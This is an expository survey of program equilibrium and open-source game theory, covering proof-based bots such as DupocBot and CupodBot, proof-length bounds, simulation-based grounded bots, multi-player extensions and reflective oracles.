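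Two copies of DupocBot(k) are in program equilibrium when k is large. Each receives 2, and a player who switched to another program could do better only by defecting while DupocBot cooperates, which DupocBot never allows. Critch sees this as a challenge to causal decision theory. If the two programs run on computers in separate rooms and display their moves at the same moment, neither move affects the other. Defection therefore looks better when judged by its causal consequences, even though no program can defect while DupocBot cooperates with it. A program benefits from cooperating because its opponent read its code before either program reached its decision.

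### Outcomes that contradict intuition

Critch and colleagues used a program they call CUPOD(k), also known as CupodBot(k), to show the effect of a proof budget. It cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, which makes it the mirror image of DupocBot. For large k, two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other, even though the program never exploits anyone and looks friendlier than DupocBot. A proof that they defect would cause them to defect, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions, such as companies, that expect their inner workings to become visible should consider moving from a policy like CupodBot's to one like DupocBot's beforehand.

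Another program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove the conditional statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". For large k, it cooperates with DupocBot and with a copy of itself, even though a stand-off might seem likely between two copies that are each ready to cooperate only if the other does. A probabilistic variant of DupocBot cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two copies of this variant meet and q is at least one half, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9.

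Even specialists can get these matches wrong. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues set its match against CooperateBot as an exercise, marked it "easy", and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k DIMCID defects against every opponent. Whatever the opponent does, if there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is also provable, because its first half is false, and so DIMCID does defect.

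The paper by Critch and colleagues poses ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues have since taken up four of them, using their own proof system.

| | Problem | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself | not taken up |
| 2 | Find when a population containing DupocBots evolves to reward provable cooperation | not taken up in general |
| 3 | DupocBot against CupodBot | settled: DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |
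| 4 | Run two DupocBots on an ordinary computer, with a practical proof search | not taken up |
| 5 | CupodBot against CIMCIC | reduced to questions about proof length |
| 6 | DupocBot against DIMCID | settled: both defect |
| 7 | Extend the bounded theorem to the whole logic of provability, keeping track of proof lengths | not taken up |
| 8 | Make the program that computes matches between modal agents report the budgets needed | not taken up |
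| 9 | Build a PrudentBot with a proof budget | settled: it exists |
| 10 | Build an agent for a game with a third, more harmful action, which aims for the best outcome it can prove | not taken up |

A PrudentBot with a budget may not behave like the original. Whether it cooperates with itself depends on another unsettled question about proof length.

Simulations provide some evidence on the second problem. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. In some, only DupocBot survived, but in most it shared the population with CooperateBot and a program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates with CooperateBot. Two of the match results used in these simulations depend on an assumption about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, about 96% of the populations reached full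 cooperation.

For the fourth problem, the theorem works for any search order, but a brute-force search is hopeless in practice. If the two programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second, so Critch and colleagues expect that the match can run on a present-day retail computer. Part of the problem is to find out how much the two programs could differ before a practical search failed.

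### Where the method stops working

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly because their setup assumes that the players exchange source code with perfect reliability.

Duclaux and colleagues drop that assumption. Each program receives only a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs it faces. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would knowingly cooperate with is high enough. When the threshold was one half, full cooperation became an equilibrium once the information removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent, or 7% if the signal was based on how similar the programs' code was. When programs required certainty, full cooperation needed complete transparency. This kind of DupocBot can lose its protection against exploitation, because its proofs are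 about programs the opponent might be, and the actual opponent may not be among them.

Cooperation also depends on the players' proof systems, although these need not be the same. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that both systems include a common system in which Löb's theorem holds, and that the common system can prove that both include it. The two systems may even contradict each other. A FairBot that assumes PA is consistent will cooperate with one that assumes PA is inconsistent, because both can use the proof in PA. But the second FairBot is the one described earlier as exploitable, so an agent that can cooperate in this way is not necessarily safe.

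An agent must also be able to understand its opponent. If a program's code is too tangled for a short proof that it will cooperate, DupocBot defects, even if the program would have cooperated. Clear code can cause the same problem. Barasz and colleagues describe WaitFairBot, an agent that resembles FairBot. Its designer chooses a number K, and neither PA+K nor any weaker system can prove that WaitFairBot cooperates. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough.

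Some opponents punish the behaviour that makes FairBot successful. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot. More generally, for any program there is an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others, so no program is the best choice against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues think that agents like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they have no formal argument for this.

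Finally, the method works only if both players are willing to make the same prediction come true. In Matching Pennies, one player always wants to falsify it. Suppose the mismatcher plays tails if PA proves that its opponent plays heads, and plays heads otherwise. It beats a matcher that always plays heads and one that always plays tails. But it loses to a matcher that plays tails if PA proves that 0 equals 1, and heads otherwise. This matcher plays heads, but PA cannot prove that it does, since the proof would establish PA's own consistency. The mismatcher therefore plays heads too. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* extends this result to all modal agents. Even if a player picks a program at random from some probability distribution, the other player has a reply that wins with probability as close to 1 as desired, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

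## A true fact about an opponent that may be too long to prove

DupocBot(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof, of at most k symbols, that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues describe a simple opponent that will certainly cooperate, but nobody knows whether a short enough proof of this exists.

The opponent, CupodTrollBot(k), is meant to cooperate with every program except CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that its opponent's code is exactly the code of CupodBot(k), although it could check this by comparing the two texts. It defects if it finds such a proof and cooperates otherwise.

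When CupodTrollBot meets DupocBot, the statement it tries to prove is false. A sound system cannot prove it, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates, whatever k is. DupocBot, however, needs a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates, written in the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues call S. CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails, so the proof has to establish that failure. Since both programs have the same budget, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that no proof of at most k symbols establishes CupodTrollBot's statement.

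A successful search is easier to confirm than a failed one, because S only has to check the proof that the search found, and a failed search leaves no such evidence.

### A failed search that S cannot confirm within the budget

Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that S can't always confirm a failed search within the search's own budget. AntiBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It is a diagonal program with a budget, so it always halts.

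Suppose that whenever a program's search of budget k fails, S has a proof of at most k symbols that the program takes its default action. This leads to a contradiction:

1. If S had a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects, AntiBot would find it and cooperate. But S is sound, so AntiBot would also have to defect. No such proof exists.
2. AntiBot's search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.
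3. By the assumption, S has a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects.
4. This contradicts step 1, so the assumption is false.

Steps 1 and 2 do not depend on the assumption. They show that AntiBot defects and that every proof of this in S has more than k symbols. Such proofs exist because AntiBot halts, and a complete record of its run would serve as one.

AntiBot does not settle the match between DupocBot and CupodTrollBot. AntiBot searches for a proof of a true statement about itself, while CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of a false statement that S can easily refute. So there might still be a short proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

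### The bounded consistency problem

Con(n) is the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S cannot prove that Con(n) holds for every n. But it can prove each case, such as Con(1000), because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, point out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with n, so a proof that checks them one by one is extremely long. The bounded consistency problem is to determine how long the shortest proof of Con(n) is, and in particular whether a proof of about n symbols exists.

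The failure of CupodTrollBot's search is almost the same statement as Con(k):

- If S contained a contradiction slightly shorter than k, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of anything, including the claim that DupocBot is CupodBot. CupodTrollBot's search would then succeed. So a proof that the search fails needs only a few more lines to become a proof of Con(n) for some n just below k.
- S has a short proof that DupocBot and CupodBot have different code. If CupodTrollBot found a proof that they have the same code, the two proofs together would form a contradiction only slightly longer than k. So a proof of Con(n) for some n just above k needs only a few more lines to become a proof that the search fails.

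The extra lines are short because they consist mainly of the number k, which takes about log k symbols to write. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if DupocBot finds its proof within k symbols, then S can prove Con(n) in k symbols plus a multiple of (log k)², where n is less than k by at most a multiple of log k. They therefore leave the outcome of the match open. With the earlier payoffs, the two possibilities are as follows.

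| Shortest proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates | DupocBot | CupodTrollBot | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most k symbols | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 |
| more than k symbols | defects | cooperates | 3, −1 |

If the proof is too long, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot still cooperates. DupocBot therefore does better, and CupodTrollBot does worse because it is hard to verify.

### What is known about the length

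Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that every proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. He also asked whether there are proofs of at most polynomial length in n. Pudlák later proved that there are, and he recounts this history in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016).

The lower bound comes from a sentence that means "I have no proof of at most m symbols". The statement "AntiBot(m) defects" is just such a sentence, since AntiBot defects exactly when that statement has no proof of at most m symbols. We can therefore use AntiBot to follow the argument:

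1. Suppose S had a proof of at most m symbols that AntiBot(m) defects. S could verify that proof in about m^c symbols, for some constant c, and conclude that AntiBot cooperates. This would give a contradiction of about m^c symbols.
2. So if S has no contradiction of that length, AntiBot(m) defects. S can prove this implication in a few lines.
3. Every proof that AntiBot(m) defects has more than m symbols. A proof of Con(m^c) must therefore have nearly m symbols, or adding those few lines would give a proof that is too short.
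4. If n is m^c, this means that a proof of Con(n) needs nearly n^(1/c) symbols.

The bound depends on how efficiently S can verify its own proofs. Duclaux and colleagues prove a bound on the work this takes that grows as the 16th power of a proof's length. With c = 16, the argument gives a minimum on the order of ten symbols when n is 10^16, which is far too weak to decide the match. Pudlák obtained a much better bound, a multiple of n/(log n)², for systems with an extra rule for naming an object once its existence has been proved.

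*The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) explains how to obtain the polynomial upper bound without checking every proof separately. S cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, but a proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and S can define truth for those. It can then prove that the axioms among them are true and that each inference rule preserves truth. Every line of such a proof is therefore true, so no line can be "0 equals 1".

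This method gives a polynomial bound for Peano Arithmetic. Pudlák improved it to a linear bound for certain systems with finitely many axioms, again with the extra rule, but Peano Arithmetic has infinitely many axioms. Even a linear bound might not be enough, because a proof of 2n symbols does not fit in a budget of n. The outcome of the match depends on the exact length of the proof, and possibly on details such as how S counts symbols.

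### Unequal budgets and proof systems

The polynomial bound does settle the case where DupocBot has a much larger budget than its opponent. If CupodTrollBot keeps the budget k and DupocBot's budget is a high enough power of k, DupocBot finds the proof and both cooperate. DupocBot may not even need a brute-force search, because according to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a program can write out proofs of statements like Con(n) in polynomial time.

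A stronger proof system would help even more. If DupocBot's system has the consistency of S as an axiom, it can prove Con(n) by substituting n into that axiom, which takes about log n symbols. DupocBot would then cooperate with a CupodTrollBot that still used S, as long as k was large enough. PrudentBot relies on a stronger system for the same reason. But if CupodTrollBot also used the stronger system, DupocBot would again have to prove that a search in its own system fails.

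DupocBot's task seems hardest when only CupodTrollBot has the stronger system. DupocBot then has to prove in S that a search in the stronger system fails. Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial in k bounds the length of these proofs. If he is right, raising DupocBot's budget to a fixed power of k would not be enough for every k.

This conjecture is unproven, and a proof is likely to be difficult to find. As Freund and Pakhomov note, proving it would also show that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. They also show that the proofs are not always so long when the system is stronger. For example, they add to Peano Arithmetic an axiom of "slow consistency", which is weaker than ordinary consistency but still unprovable in Peano Arithmetic. Peano Arithmetic has proofs of length polynomial in n that this stronger system contains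 no contradiction of at most n symbols.

### Settling a match by swapping the actions

The match between DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) seems to pose the same difficulty, because each program takes its default action if it fails to find a proof about the other. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look the same except that C and D are exchanged, which suggests, but does not prove, that they must play opposite actions. Critch and colleagues pointed out that exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker they both use. If the checker treats the two actions differently, a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about defection.

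Duclaux and colleagues designed S to treat the actions alike. They state its axiom about the constants for "cooperate" and "defect" twice, the second time with the constants exchanged, and then argue as follows:

1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two constants throughout. The axioms of arithmetic do not mention them, each copy of the action axiom becomes the other, and the rules of logic work for any constants. The result is a valid proof of the swapped statement, with the same number of symbols.
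2. A search for a statement therefore succeeds exactly when a search for the swapped statement with the same budget does.
3. So if we swap the actions in the code of both players, both players' moves are swapped too.
4. This swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so the match is the same as before with the players in the opposite order. By step 3, DupocBot now plays the opposite of what CupodBot played before. But DupocBot's move against CupodBot has not changed, so the two programs play opposite actions.
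5. DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 3 depends on how S refers to programs. S represents each program by a number, and exchanging the action constants does not change an ordinary numeral. Duclaux and colleagues instead name each program with an expression that contains the constants, so exchanging them turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

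The result holds at every budget because the argument requires no estimate of proof length. CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, but the argument also shows that neither program finds a proof of what its opponent does. Neither fact therefore has a proof of k symbols or fewer, however large k is.

The same argument does not settle DupocBot's match against CupodTrollBot, because the two programs are not mirror images. Swapping the actions in CupodTrollBot gives a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent is DupocBot. The symmetry shows only that the match between this new program and CupodBot is also undecided.

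### The Lean formalisation and the undecided pairs

Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, verified every theorem, so the results do not depend on trusting the agents. Readers still have to judge whether the definitions express what the researchers intended, but the results rest on only ten definitions beyond those in an existing library of logic.

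About 96,000 of the lines prove that S can verify its own proofs with polynomial overhead, which the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires. Lean checks proofs about what the programs would do, rather than playing the matches. Some of these results hold at every budget, and others only above a threshold that the proofs do not calculate. For an undecided match, Lean checks what happens both if the required proof fits within the budget and if it does not.

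The eight programs in the population simulations described earlier form 36 pairs, counting each program's match against itself. Only two pairs are undecided, DupocBot against DBot and DupocBot against EBot:

- DBot runs its opponent's code against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does there.
- EBot first runs its opponent against DefectBot, and defects if the opponent cooperates there. If not, it runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. A third test covers the remaining opponents.

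DupocBot defects against DefectBot and, for large k, cooperates with CooperateBot, so both DBot and EBot cooperate with it. But to prove that they cooperate, DupocBot has to show that its own proof search fails when it faces DefectBot. It cooperates with DBot or EBot if the proof fits within the budget, and defects otherwise.

This problem does not arise against TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. DupocBot's search succeeds against CooperateBot, and S has a short proof that it does. DupocBot and TitForTatBot therefore cooperate when k is large.

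In the main simulations, Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the proofs needed in undecided matches exceed the budget, but none of their theorems depends on this. In a larger table of twelve programs, nine of the 78 pairs are undecided, including DupocBot against CupodTrollBot. All nine involve either DupocBot or CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

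The outcome of CIMCIC's match against CupodBot depends on which of two proofs can be found within the budget. If CIMCIC can prove that its cooperation implies CupodBot's, both cooperate. If it cannot, but CupodBot can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither bot finds its proof, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

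## Programs that simulate their opponent and sometimes stop at random

A program that cannot find a proof about its opponent can still run the opponent's code, but two programs that do only this simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple way to end the regress. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
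2. Otherwise, run the opponent's code against this program and copy the result.

### How the simulations end

When two grounded bots meet, the first will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. But each bot has a probability ε of cooperating at once, which ends the chain. The probability of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The match therefore halts with probability 1, although an endless run is still conceivable.

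The average number of simulations in a chain is the sum of (1 − ε)^n over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which equals (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.05, the average is 19. About half of all chains have at most 13 simulations, and about one in 170 reaches 100. Each player runs its own chain, so a match takes 38 simulations on average.

The last bot in a chain of simulations cooperates, the bot that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate every time, and chance affects only how long they take. The match halts even if only one of the two programs can stop at random, because that program appears at every second step of the chain.

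### What a defector gains

The grounded bot cooperates with probability ε against a program that always defects. With the earlier payoffs, the defector therefore expects 3ε, or 0.15 if ε is 0.05. If it had cooperated, both players would have received 2.

An opponent could also defect only some of the time, with probability q. The simulated opponent gets the same input as the real one, so it cannot tell that it is in a simulation and defects with the same probability. The grounded bot then defects with probability (1 − ε)q. In this game a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and pays 1 to cooperate, so the opponent's expected payoff is

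3(1 − (1 − ε)q) − (1 − q) = 2 − (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, every increase in q lowers this payoff. Two grounded bots are therefore in program equilibrium for any positive ε up to 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which every payoff is higher by 1.

A smaller ε leaves less for a defector to gain, but takes longer.

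| ε | Average simulations per player | Payoff to a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.003 |

### Tit for tat in a single round

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating without running a simulation corresponds to the first round, and the opponent's simulated move takes the place of its previous move. The same method turns any strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program for the one-shot game, and the program shares properties with the strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it.

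Stopping at random also lets Copier and Reverser, the two simulators in Matching Pennies, finish. Suppose Copier plays heads with probability ε and otherwise copies its simulation of Reverser. Let c be the overall probability that Copier plays heads. Reverser does the opposite of a simulated Copier, so it plays heads with probability 1 − c. Then c = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − c), which gives c = 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.513 if ε is 0.05. Copier wins very slightly less than half the time.

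Like tit for tat, the grounded bot cooperates with CooperateBot, which it could safely exploit. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Oesterheld how serious a fault this is. Oesterheld replied that a CooperateBot may be part of a larger strategy. Its designer might choose at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that checks behaviour towards the second, and so on. The second program would then defect against a player that exploits CooperateBot. He thought exploiting CooperateBots made more sense in real tournaments, where he guessed around 30% of entries fundamentally don't work.

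A program could try to identify such opponents by first simulating them against a simple program such as DefectBot. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that this test is easy to defeat. The opponent can see which program it faces, so it can recognise the test and behave differently in the real match.

### Three or more players

The obvious extension to two opponents is to simulate both of them with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, each call leads to 1.9 further calls on average, so the simulations multiply faster than they stop. Let f be the probability that the whole process halts. It halts if the program stops at once or if both of its simulations halt, so f = ε + (1 − ε)f². This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that when ε is below one half, the halting probability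 is at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.05, the programs fail to halt about 95% of the time.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the problem, and in some games this is enough to sustain cooperation. In one three-player dilemma, each cooperator gives 1 to everyone, including itself, while a defector keeps 2. If one player always defects, each of the others defects with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), because it may simulate the defector directly or simulate the third player, who may have copied the defector. The defector gains 1 from its own move and loses 1 for each of the others that defects, so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3.

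This approach fails when the players need to know who defected first. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can punish either one by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3, so player 1 doesn't know which of them to punish.

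Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. Each program takes a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input and looks for the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first small one, so the program acts as if it were in round 4 of an imaginary repeated game:

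- To find the moves in round 3, it runs every program, including itself, with the first number removed.
- Removing two numbers gives the moves in round 2.
- Removing three gives round 1. The sequence now starts with 0.02, so every program moves without simulating anyone.

All the simulations end at the same number, so they cannot multiply forever. The program also has a complete history of play, so it can use strategies that the original grounded bot could not, such as defecting forever after a single defection. The expected running time is infinite if at least two players have an ε below one half and recompute every simulation, even though the programs halt with probability 1. If they store and reuse results, the expected time is finite and grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, provided that their strategies are quick to compute.

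### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

The payoffs these programs can reach in equilibrium depend on whether the players share a source of randomness. If every program receives the same random sequence, the match is equivalent to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then reach, in equilibrium, any average payoffs available to the players, including those that require coordinating moves with a shared coin, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others can force on them. This is close to Tennenholtz's result, which relies on comparing program texts, but it does not require the players to submit identical code.

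The players still have to coordinate on the random source and on ε. Oesterheld told Filan that the programs would still halt if one player chose a slightly different ε, but that the match would no longer correspond to a repeated game. The programs must also be ready to punish players who use private random numbers, since simulations cannot predict moves that depend on them. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether private random numbers affect a program's output, so the programs check only whether their opponent reads any.

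Without a shared source of random numbers, each program has to use its own in its simulations. The simulated moves may differ from the opponents' real moves and from those in other players' simulations. If a player defects with probability q, each other player may detect this with probability at most q, independently of one another and of the player's real move. Apart from borderline cases, Cooper and colleagues' programs can sustain an outcome exactly when the players can reach it by randomising independently and can choose punishments that make every such partial defection unprofitable.

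Independent detection does no harm in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The average effect of a punishment then depends on how often each player punishes, whether or not they do so at the same time. In such games, simulation can again sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently and that exceed each player's minimum. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the game in which player 1 moves money between the other two are both of this kind. In the second game, defecting gains a player 5 and brings two punishments of 3 each, so it lowers the player's average payoff if ε is below 1/6.

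Other games give a different result. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect and nobody hires a lawyer, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. If two or more pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. The threat of two lawyers would deter pirate 1 from defecting, but the other two pirates have to hire them together.

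Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one player's simulations. If the others respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 expects 10.75. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 expects about 10.66. Both are more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. With a shared random source, however, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the same game.

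Some programs can do better by simulating their opponent more than once. In a trust game, player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to player 2, who then receives 6 and can either return 4 (be fair) or keep everything (be greedy). Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player is fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability q, its expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). This is 2.25 when q is 1/4, more than the 2 it would get by always being fair. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q). This is never more than 2, so player 2 has no reason to be greedy. Player 2 can submit a program that is always fair and simulates nobody, so the simulations halt.

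Even so, no set of programs that use one another's code only by running it, against each other or against further programs of the same kind, can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues' argument considers how deep each program's simulations go, which depends on its random numbers:

1. A player can choose to defect only when its own depth is at least t. The others can detect this only when their depth is at least t + 1.
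2. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from that depth on. To deter this, pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
3. Pirate 2 could then defect from depth t + 1 on. To deter this, pirate 1 must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4.
4. But t was the greatest depth that pirate 1 reached with that probability, so this is impossible.

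Exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain without shared randomness remains an open question.

### Meeting a program that uses proofs

Two designers who both want cooperation might choose different methods. Oesterheld shows that the grounded bot and the main proof-based programs still cooperate with each other. To simplify the argument, he lets the proof-based programs search proofs of any length.

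In a match between DupocBot and the grounded bot, Peano Arithmetic can prove two facts from their code. DupocBot cooperates if there is a proof that the grounded bot cooperates. The grounded bot cooperates if DupocBot does, since it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move. So Peano Arithmetic can prove that if the grounded bot provably cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic therefore proves that the grounded bot cooperates. DupocBot finds this proof, so both bots cooperate.

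CIMCIC doesn't even need Löb's theorem, because the grounded bot's code directly implies that it cooperates if CIMCIC does.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the grounded bot, because it cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, and the grounded bot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version instead requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version and the grounded bot cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. For example, if ε is 0.05, a θ of 0.95 works, but with a θ of 0.99 PrudentBot defects and the grounded bot cooperates only 5% of the time. If ε is at most 2/3 and θ is at most 1 − ε, any two of the four programs are in program equilibrium and cooperate. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, defects against all four.

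These proofs require very little reasoning about probability because Oesterheld treats the random bits as an input. For example, a grounded bot with ε = 1/8 cooperates outright if the first three bits are all 0. A proof in Peano Arithmetic then needs only two cases, depending on whether the input starts with three zeros.

### What simulation costs

A bot can simulate an opponent even if nobody can analyse the opponent's code. Cooper and colleagues consider this a practical advantage over proofs, which may be impossible to find for a program such as a large neural network. But the opponent has to halt when simulated. If it runs forever, the grounded bot has a 1 − ε probability of never moving.

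An opponent that does halt may still take a long time. For the grounded bot, simulating DupocBot(k) means running its whole proof search. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for at most one second and defects if it has no answer by then. BudgetBot can cooperate with the grounded bot, but only if the chain of simulations finishes in time.

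Filan thought the long exchange between two grounded bots was a little wasteful. Oesterheld suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the number of simulations at random without running them. It could also determine that copying "cooperate" any number of times still gives "cooperate". This would save time against familiar opponents, but other programs would still have to run in full.

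Simulation also gives weaker assurance than a proof when the opponent uses randomness. Duclaux and colleagues note that a completed run proves what a deterministic program does. If the program flips coins, however, a run shows only what it did on one set of flips, and the real match uses another set.

If the opponent cooperates half the time and ε is 0.05, the grounded bot cooperates with probability 0.525, independently of the opponent's real move. In about 26% of matches, it cooperates while the opponent defects, which never happens to a DupocBot that relies on a sound proof system. But an opponent that defects with probability q scores on average only 4εq more than the grounded bot, which is at most 0.2 when ε is 0.05.

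## The program that contradicts its own forecast, and the oracle that can answer it

Simulating an opponent that flips coins shows only what it did on one set of flips, but the player may need to know the odds of each move. Suppose a device could report, for any program and any number p, whether the program outputs 1 with probability above or below p. If programs can query the device about themselves, a program can check whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above or below one half, then output 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if it is "below". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls this program a "liar" machine. It is the diagonal program from Matching Pennies, with the device in place of the predictor.

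No fixed answer is correct. If the device always answers "above", the liar always outputs 0, and if it always answers "below", the liar always outputs 1. But if the device flips a fair coin to choose its answer, the liar outputs 1 with probability one half. Both answers are then correct, as long as "above" means "at least one half" and "below" means "at most one half". A reflective oracle is a device whose answers are consistent in this way for all programs at once.

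### The definition

A question to the oracle O is a pair (M, p). M is a probabilistic Turing machine that may itself query O, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with O. Fallenstein and colleagues call O reflective if the following holds for every p and every M that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1:

- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
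- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) = p, then O(M, p) may be 0 or 1, with any probabilities.

M can query O, so P(M = 1) can depend on O's answers. The definition is therefore a condition that all the answers must satisfy together, and it does not give a way to calculate them.

Each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness (Kusum, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*), so its answers are independent even when a question is repeated. A table giving the probability of the answer 1 for each question therefore describes an oracle completely.

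A program can use the oracle to estimate P(M = 1) by repeated halving. It queries the oracle at p = 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty queries narrow the probability down to an interval about one millionth wide. No number of queries can establish that the probability is exactly 0.3, for example, because if it is, the oracle may answer the query at 0.3 in any way, including always returning 1.

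### Three programs that ask about themselves

Let L be the liar machine with threshold p, which outputs 1 − O(L, p), and let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1 on the query (L, p). L then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than p, the definition of a reflective oracle would require x = 1, making 1 − x equal to 0, which is not greater than p. If 1 − x were less than p, the definition would require x = 0, making 1 − x equal to 1, which is not less than p. So 1 − x must equal p, and the oracle must return 1 with probability 1 − p.

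*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin flip when p = 0.5. When p = 0.3, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7, as the table shows.

| Probability that the oracle answers 1 | Probability that L outputs 1 | Answer the definition requires | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
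| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | no |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | either | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

A program that repeats the oracle's answer has more than one solution. Let R output O(R, 1/2), and let x again be the probability that the answer is 1, so R outputs 1 with probability x. If x is above 1/2, the definition requires x = 1, and if x is below 1/2, it requires x = 0. Both values are consistent, and so is x = 1/2, where the definition doesn't constrain x. If the oracle forecasts that R will output a particular bit, R outputs that bit.

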